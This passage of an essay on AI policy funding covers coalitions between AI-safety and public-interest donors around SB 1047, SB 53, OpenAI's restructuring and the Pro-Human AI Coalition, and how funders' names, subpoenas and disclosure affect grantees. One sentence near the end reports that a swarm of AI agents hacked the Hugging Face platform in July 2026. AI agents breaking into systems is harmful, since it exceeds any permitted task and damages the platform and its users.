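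In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. That would ease the conflict, though someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full text isn't out yet.

Keeping the states' power to regulate didn't guarantee that they would use it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relied mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that month despite a technology trade group's request for a veto.

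### The split over SB 1047

The year before the Senate vote, part of the same alliance had tried to pass a law, California's SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. According to the New York Times, as quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, State Senator Scott Wiener got the idea at San Francisco "A.I. salons", where young researchers and activists discussed the technology's future.

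California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and organizing support. SB 1047's sponsors came from both constituencies. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode Justice worked with Economic Security California Action, whose parent organization campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies. The sponsors don't appear to have had a joint fund, although the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice both received money from catastrophic-risk donors.

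The sponsors won wide support outside the safety field, including from the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and more than 180 artists. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies joined them, as did over 70 academics, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Supporters argued that the companies building the most powerful models should have to take precautions before a disaster, not just pay for the damage afterward.

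Mozilla, whose foundation later helped start Humanity AI, opposed the bill. It compared AI to the early internet and said that a few large companies already dominated the field. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) argues that the bill would increase this concentration, hurt open-source developers and make AI "less safe — not more." Open-source developers might have been sued over what strangers did with a downloaded model. The bill's defenders answered that hardly any open-source projects spend $100 million on training. Most small developers don't, but many of them build on large models released by companies like Meta, which might have stopped releasing them.

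Unions and a women's organization supported a bill about catastrophes, while a public-interest funder opposed it because the funder gave more weight to openness and competition. The two constituencies therefore didn't oppose each other as blocs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also describes rifts among AI scientists, technology companies and policymakers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He supported its aims but objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky decisions. Industry shared this objection, and many public-interest groups also prefer to regulate how people use AI. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to continue in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

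Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored another bill, SB 53, in 2025, this time with the Secure AI Project as the third sponsor. It mainly required developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported the bill, as did Anthropic. SB 53 became law that September.

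The wider support required concessions. According to the same analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep some risk assessments private. Another amendment added a small preemption clause that barred California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for these models.

Economic Security California Action, whose main interests are economic, worked on both bills and seems to have mattered a good deal. A funder looking for a shared grantee might do better with a group like this, which can explain a safety bill to unions, than with a new organization set up to represent both fields.

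### The OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that company into a more conventional business with much less nonprofit control. California charities feared that investors would end up with assets that legally had to serve the public.

On January 29, 2025, a group of 27 leaders of California organizations asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) lists them all. About a dozen ran foundations or other grantmakers, including the James Irvine Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Kapor Foundation, the last two of which later joined Humanity AI. Others worked on housing, Latino wealth or the rights of Asian Americans,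 and none of the 27 led an AI safety organization.

Their model was the health insurer Blue Cross of California. When it moved most of its business to a for-profit company in the 1990s, regulators pressed it to put more than $3 billion into two independent foundations. One of them, the California Endowment, signed the OpenAI letter, as did the California Wellness Foundation, which was created through a similar conversion at the insurer Health Net.

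In April the coalition, known as EyesOnOpenAI, filed a formal petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) puts the coalition's membership at about 60 and says that the petition obliged Bonta to respond. The coalition now included labor advocates as well as charities and funders. The Economic Security Project, whose California arm had sponsored SB 1047, took part. The San Francisco Foundation and the advocacy group LatinoProsperity led the effort, and the funders in the coalition probably paid for much of the work themselves.

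People worried about catastrophic risk mostly made a separate appeal. Two weeks after the petition, a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Fortune covered both efforts, which put pressure on the same officials in the same month but were more parallel than joint.

The two campaigns also wanted different remedies, and a full victory for either could have left the other with little of what it wanted. The charities wanted the assets moved to an independent nonprofit (KPBS, 2025). That nonprofit could have spent billions on public needs but would have had no say over how OpenAI built its models. The former employees wanted the original nonprofit to keep control so it could put safety ahead of profit.

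In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in the foundation's *News Round-Up* that the new plan did not address the nonprofit's independence from "profit-seeking". The attorneys general approved a revised structure in October.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a 26% stake worth roughly $130 billion. In San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition had valued the charitable assets at over $300 billion. That was about what investors thought the whole company was worth at the time, so the outcome looks less like a defeat than it would from comparing the two figures alone.

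The foundation controls the board through special shares, which also give it authority over safety and security decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its entire 26% stake, but that the company's articles don't define which decisions count as safety and security decisions. On paper, the result is closer to what the former employees wanted. The charities got a foundation that is very rich but not independent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and Irvine's president, Don Howard, later told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that an early $40.5 million round of grants was "embarrassingly small".

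The coalition's contribution is hard to determine because OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Musk, criticism from Nobel laureates and an investigation that Bonta had already begun. Still, the case shows that foundations can act in their own names when the decision belongs to a regulator, because the tax rules on lobbying cover attempts to change legislation, not petitions asking an attorney general to enforce existing law. Coefficient Giving could have signed such a petition as easily as Omidyar did. But critics of a company may face demands for information. OpenAI later subpoenaed several nonprofits, as the next section describes.

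### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the clearest case of donors from both groups helping to run the same organization. It aims to steer AI toward helping people instead of replacing them.

The coalition grew out of a declaration that the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026. According to the institute's Hardin (2026), faith groups, labor unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations worked on the text at several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its endorsers include Omidyar Network's chief executive, the AFL-CIO (the largest US labor federation) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

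*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines both groups' concerns. It calls for independent safety standards and limits on companies' influence over their own regulation. Under its principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who was responsible, and AI used in law, medicine or therapy should meet the same duties as a human professional. A union and a safety laboratory can both sign this without agreeing on which harm is most likely. To turn it into a bill, they would have to agree on much more, such as who sets the standards and which models they cover.

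The coalition launched on September 15, 2026, with more than 50 organizations, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Reisman reports in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (2026) that it had more than 60 by mid-November. One co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute. Another, Frank McCourt, is a real-estate billionaire whose Project Liberty wants people to have more control over their data online. Tomicah Tillemann is the chief executive.

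The Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee has five organizations, including one catastrophic-risk funder, the Future of Life Institute, and one public-interest funder, Omidyar Network. The others are Project Liberty, Ergo Impact and the Canadian research institute Mila. The coalition's members are similarly mixed. They include AI Safety Asia and an Oxford group that studies AI governance, as well as the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Aspen Digital, an Omidyar grantee. The largest donors in the two groups, MacArthur, Ford and Coefficient Giving, are not on the steering committee.

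It isn't clear who funds the coalition. Its website doesn't give a budget, and the steering committee members may be contributing money, staff time or only their names. If Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute are both paying, this would be co-funding, and probably the most important case so far. Even then, joint action came before co-funding, because the declaration was finished six months before the coalition launched.

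The coalition plans to work on policy, public messaging, markets, the design of AI systems and cooperation among "middle powers". Astralis and Macroscopic already fund work on the last of these. By early December 2026, less than three months after its launch, the coalition had produced little beyond its membership and plans. Reisman, who had long argued for such an alliance, still calls it only "the start" and hopes it will take on social media too.

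The hardest part may be designing AI systems that are both "safe" and "open", which is roughly what Mozilla and SB 1047's sponsors disagreed about. If the coalition's members agree on when a company should release a powerful model for anyone to download, they will resolve a question that the two constituencies could not resolve in 2024.

### Whether shared money came first

There is no clear evidence that funders from both groups jointly funded the work in any of these four cases before their grantees acted together. The fights over SB 1047 and preemption seem to have had no joint funding. In the OpenAI case, public-interest funders acted directly, and the safety side ran its own campaign. Only the Pro-Human AI Coalition may have brought in joint money, and any such money came after the joint action.

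Money still mattered. The Senate dropped the moratorium within hours of a deal collapsing, and only groups that already had staff could respond that fast. Much of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MacArthur give is general support, so separate funders may have made joint campaigns possible by leaving their grantees free to join them. These cases don't show whether a shared fund would have achieved more.

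These campaigns are also not a fair sample, because coalitions that win publicize it and those that fall apart over a draft letter usually leave no record. SB 1047 is well known because it reached the governor's desk. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Ethics and safety groups may have tried and failed to cooperate on dozens of the others.

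Blocking a bill also takes much less agreement than writing one. Suppose a bill has five disputed clauses, and each constituency independently has a 70% chance of accepting each clause. The chance that both accept all five is about 3%, while the chance that each objects to at least one, not necessarily the same one, is about 69%. Real groups trade clauses and put up with some they dislike, so the true gap is smaller, but the 99 to 1 vote is still a poor guide to how easily the two constituencies could write a law together.

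SB 53 is a better guide. Passing it required another year after SB 1047 was vetoed and much weaker penalties, and two of its three sponsors had already worked together on the earlier bill. General support may be the most useful contribution private foundations can make to such a campaign, because it keeps groups going until a second attempt.

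## When a funder's name helps or harms the recipient

Ethics and safety groups have campaigned together while keeping separate donors. Taking money from the other side's donors is a closer tie, and opponents can look it up. The case for keeping donors separate depends on how much that tie harms a group in practice.

### How a donor's name could do damage

A Senate aide who distrusts Dustin Moskovitz may give less weight to a report he funded, even if the report is sound. An opponent can bring up the donor instead of answering the argument. People with no strong views on AI, such as an insurer or a newspaper editor, may avoid the funded group just to stay out of trouble. But a funder's name can also help, as the Ford Foundation's might among a civil rights group's allies.

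No published experiment seems to have varied the name of an AI funder and measured readers' trust, so the best evidence comes from other fields. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 doctors summaries of trials of fictional drugs, and 269 replied. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality and, at random, named either a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder.

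Naming a drug company as a trial's funder, rather than naming no funder, cut the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half the doctors would otherwise have been willing, about 40% would still be. Doctors marked down good trials as much as poor ones. Quality still mattered more than funding, since a high-quality trial roughly tripled the odds compared with a medium-quality one.

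Another medical experiment found no penalty. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues report a trial of about 1,500 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal. The average quality rating was about 2.7 out of 5 whether or not reviewers were randomly assigned to see the authors' financial disclosures. These reviewers judged whole papers, while the doctors had only short summaries. A busy legislative aide is probably more like the doctors.

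For advocacy, the nearest comparison is election advertising. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attack ads from unfamiliar groups were more persuasive than ads from candidates, but lost this advantage when people learned who the groups' donors were.

These results may not apply well to AI. A drug company profits if doctors believe its trial, whereas Ford makes no money from a report on hiring software. Ford's name would therefore probably harm a grantee less. Donors who own shares in AI companies are more like the drug company.

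Whether a gift is worth accepting also depends on its size. If the funder's name caused a loss of a fifth, roughly the drop among the doctors, only very large gifts would be worth accepting.

### The Washington fellows and FTX

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

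Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw Congress away from bias and privacy and toward a licensing system that only the biggest AI companies could cope with. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. It had granted $30 million to OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

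Horizon answered that it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most.

There is little evidence that Horizon lost anything. None of the congressional offices that answered Politico disowned its fellow, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired one full-time. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that the program made more than 150 placements over three years and expanded into Texas. Some offices may have quietly stopped taking fellows, but the program as a whole grew.

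The donor seems to have felt the criticism more. Semafor's media editor, Tani (2025), writes in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the coverage, especially Politico's, bothered Open Philanthropy. By the end of 2025, the organization had hired more political communications staff and changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 did much more damage to recipients, mostly because the money disappeared. Staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. Some groups also faced demands to return money. According to bankruptcy filings, FTX's new managers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received in 2022. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

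The Center for AI Safety also had a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy, made in late 2022, and went on to organize the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A second donor probably helped it more than a better-regarded first donor would have.

FTX also damaged the reputation of groups that never took its money. Three years after FTX collapsed, critics still listed its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, alongside Moskovitz as a backer of AI safety. Alexander Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage" and has "taken a lot of reputational hits".

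### Attacks on the donors since 2025

Since 2025 the attacks have come from more powerful people. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has linked hundreds of groups to a few donors.

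The donors are real, but that doesn't mean they created the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. A campaign about extinction would be unlikely to produce those fears.

In 2026, the advocacy group Bull Moose Project published *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes safety donors and Anthropic's founders as a partisan operation that has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Most of the "$43 billion" has therefore not been given away yet. The report also counts more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. When the New York Post repeated this figure, it included gifts to safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which are not donations to a party. The blog Pixel Envy called the Post's version "deceptive" in *The Proxy Battle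 Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

Still, part of the charge is hard to dismiss. Bull Moose Project says Moskovitz's own political donations total $135 million, with none going to Republicans. If that is right, his funding is a problem for a grantee that needs Republican votes, even if the grantee's own work is nonpartisan.

Safety groups have still won in Congress despite the attacks. About a month after Sacks's post, Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill, as both safety and public-interest groups had asked. The groups might have won more otherwise, but no lost vote or canceled grant clearly resulted from the attacks.

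OpenAI's subpoenas did measurable harm. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, the company demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the plan. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and less than $75,000 in revenue the year before, for the name of every donor, with dates and amounts. The founder, Tyler Johnston, then looked for legal insurance, and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute.

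Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Groups without such help would have had to pay to search their records or fight the demand in court.

OpenAI's explanation was that a competitor might be behind its critics. The Decoder quotes its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, complaining to the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them." The Future of Life Institute did receive $10 million from Musk in 2015. But Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field that he could not easily see how such speculative links mattered to the lawsuit.

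Keeping the two sets of funders apart would not have protected these groups. Their opposition to the restructuring made them targets. One was the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that says it has no relationship with Musk. Its money and lawyers made the demand much easier to handle than it was for Johnston. If donors from both sides want to protect small critics of AI companies, paying for a shared legal defense would probably help more than avoiding each other.

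### Money for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism depends mostly on catastrophic-risk donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million in grants since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Tarbell trains journalists and pays their salaries while they work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and Time, whose editors decide what they write.

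A Tarbell fellow wrote NBC News' 2025 story about OpenAI's legal demands. OpenAI complained to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, also funded Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Tani does not suggest that the complaint identified any factual error.

By Manifund's count, the Future of Life Institute had given Tarbell $150,000, or 0.6% of Tarbell's funding. OpenAI based its complaint on that grant. If the association made Tarbell's work even 1% less effective, Tarbell would have done better without the grant. By contrast, refusing Coefficient's money would make sense only if the association with Coefficient ruined nearly all of Tarbell's work.

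In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, called it a nonprofit "close to the AI safety movement". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that Tarbell had given about $400,000 over the previous four years. The first grants were $480,000 for Machine Gods, a new show made with NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence.

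Tarbell's priorities include lobbying by AI companies and AI's effects on jobs, so a public-interest foundation could support much of the program. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, notes that newsrooms keep control of all editorial decisions.

The known harm to Tarbell is small. NBC added its disclosure, and Semafor ended one fellow's placement after several weeks without giving a reason, having published none of the fellow's work. NPR accepted Tarbell's money about a year after the controversy began. None of this shows what NPR's audience thinks, and Tani warns editors to be careful about outside money when trust in the media is at a record low.

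Newsrooms also take money from AI companies, which are on the other side of the argument from safety funders. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, describes OpenAI's support, half in cash and half in product credits, for a program that places AI fellows in local news organizations. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI helped pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. A newsroom that refused only safety funders' money would be applying an odd standard.

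### Suspicion in both directions

An ethics group that takes money from Coefficient risks looking bought by technology wealth. Some likely partners already see the safety donors this way. In September 2026 the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* warned that Big Tech was "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting "extinction narratives". The Pulitzer Center, which receives money from MacArthur and Humanity AI, is one of the most obvious candidates for a shared journalism program. It would have trouble explaining to readers of that warning why it had accepted a grant from Coefficient.

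The Tarbell and Pulitzer Center fellowship programs overlap in at least one newsroom. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain has hosted a Tarbell fellow, and one of its reporters is in the Pulitzer Center's new group of fellows. A newsroom can apparently accept support from both programs while the funders remain separate.

Money directly from an AI company raises more suspicion. An early round of OpenAI Foundation grants went to 208 US nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy found nonprofit leaders uneasy about a foundation that shares all but one of its board members with the company. A renters' group can probably take such a grant safely, but a group that wants OpenAI regulated would have to explain why anyone should believe it is independent.

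Safety groups face the opposite risk, that money from progressive foundations will make them look partisan, which could also expose them to government pressure. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter about reports that Treasury officials were planning to investigate left-leaning nonprofits and perhaps revoke their tax exemptions. The reported targets included Open Society Foundations, which joined the 2023 pledge on AI. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that later that month, two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to look into the funding of groups that oppose data centers.

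A safety group that works mainly with Republicans might reasonably turn down money from Open Society because of the donor's politics. A donor's politics probably matter much less for a laboratory that tests models.

Critics can call the same grant both pro-industry and left-wing. After the Politico story, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented the fellows as serving Silicon Valley, while the Daily Caller News Foundation called their donor "left-wing". No donor would have satisfied both. It makes more sense for a group to ask what the people it needs to persuade think of a donor than to look for a donor nobody will attack.

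Expert audiences may care less about a funder's name. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyze the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Smith. OpenAI had complained about journalism that Coefficient helped fund, but it still sought help from researchers Coefficient funded.

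### Safeguards and what they answer

Each common safeguard answers a particular objection, and some are much more expensive than others.

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-share cap | One donor can dictate to the group | Critics may object to a gift of any size |
| Published donor list | The group hides who pays it | The list gives critics material |
| Independent evaluators | The donor picks people who agree with it | The donor often chooses the evaluators or how much to trust them |
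| Refusing AI-company money | The group depends on companies it should criticize | Other donors may still own AI shares |
| Giving away equity | The donor profits from the policies it supports | Friendships, marriages and old loyalties |

Caps on a single donor's share could cost a group like Tarbell most of its funding. Its donors other than Coefficient have given about $2.9 million. Under a 50% cap, Coefficient could have given only as much as they did, so Tarbell would have had $5.8 million instead of $26.0 million unless it found more donors. A cap also would not have prevented OpenAI's complaint, which was about a donor with a tiny share.

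Independent evaluators help most when outsiders know who they are. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 evaluators in 2026 were anonymous, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Donors may also intervene to protect their own reputations. In October the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "contrary to the values of SFF". A public-interest foundation that co-funds grants with such a donor should find out beforehand what might make the donor withdraw.

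Astralis has one of the strictest policies. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its budget. Even so, it had mobilized over $60 million in 2026 by August.

The rule about employees addresses a serious worry. Some groups that test Anthropic's models or campaign for tighter rules may soon rely on donors who own Anthropic shares. If a group won a rule that slowed the company down, its donors could lose money. Even without threatening anyone, those donors could favor groups whose work was less inconvenient, and the others would gradually fall behind in funding. But refusing all employees' money would also turn away people who want their employer to face stricter rules.

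On October 22, 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient does not gain financially from policies its grantees support. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

This is a good answer to much of what critics said in 2023, although "by default" leaves room for exceptions. Coefficient also gives the Against Malaria Foundation cash. If the shares did very well, Coefficient might give less cash and spend the savings elsewhere, so it could still benefit indirectly, though this interest is much weaker than owning the shares. The policy doesn't remove personal ties to Anthropic or cover gifts that Anthropic's employees make through Coefficient.

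### Secrecy or disclosure

Disclosing funders can harm the recipient. The advertising experiment suggests that people are easier to persuade when they don't know who is paying, and donor lists make recipients easier to attack. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticized Tarbell using figures Tarbell itself had published.

But the same article shows why grants rarely stay secret. The Examiner also checked the Future of Life Institute's tax filings to work out when it had given to Tarbell. US private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, so anyone who waits a year or two can find a grant from Ford. Gifts through donor-advised funds are easier to hide.

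Suppose that announcing a donor makes a group's work 5% less effective, while a journalist exposing a secret donor makes it 20% less effective. Keeping the donor secret is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. These numbers are invented, but the chance is surely higher than that when a foundation funds a group that criticizes powerful companies.

Exposure also makes ordinary contacts look suspicious. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed a proposal for licensing AI to several people at Omidyar Network and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said the proposal was unfinished. Politico obtained the email and included this contact between the two communities in a story about hidden influence. The email would hardly have been news if Alstott had published the draft and stated its funding.

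But full disclosure can put individual donors at risk. OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's complete donor list, and someone who gives $50 to a watchdog may not want a powerful company to have their name. Tarbell's rule of naming donors who give more than $10,000 seems about right for larger organizations. A very small group might need a lower threshold, since $10,000 would have been more than an eighth of the Midas Project's yearly revenue.

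The timing of disclosure also matters. NBC added its note about Tarbell only after OpenAI complained, which made an ordinary funding link look like something NBC had wanted to hide. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, but a shared journalism fund could make disclosure at first publication a condition of the grant.
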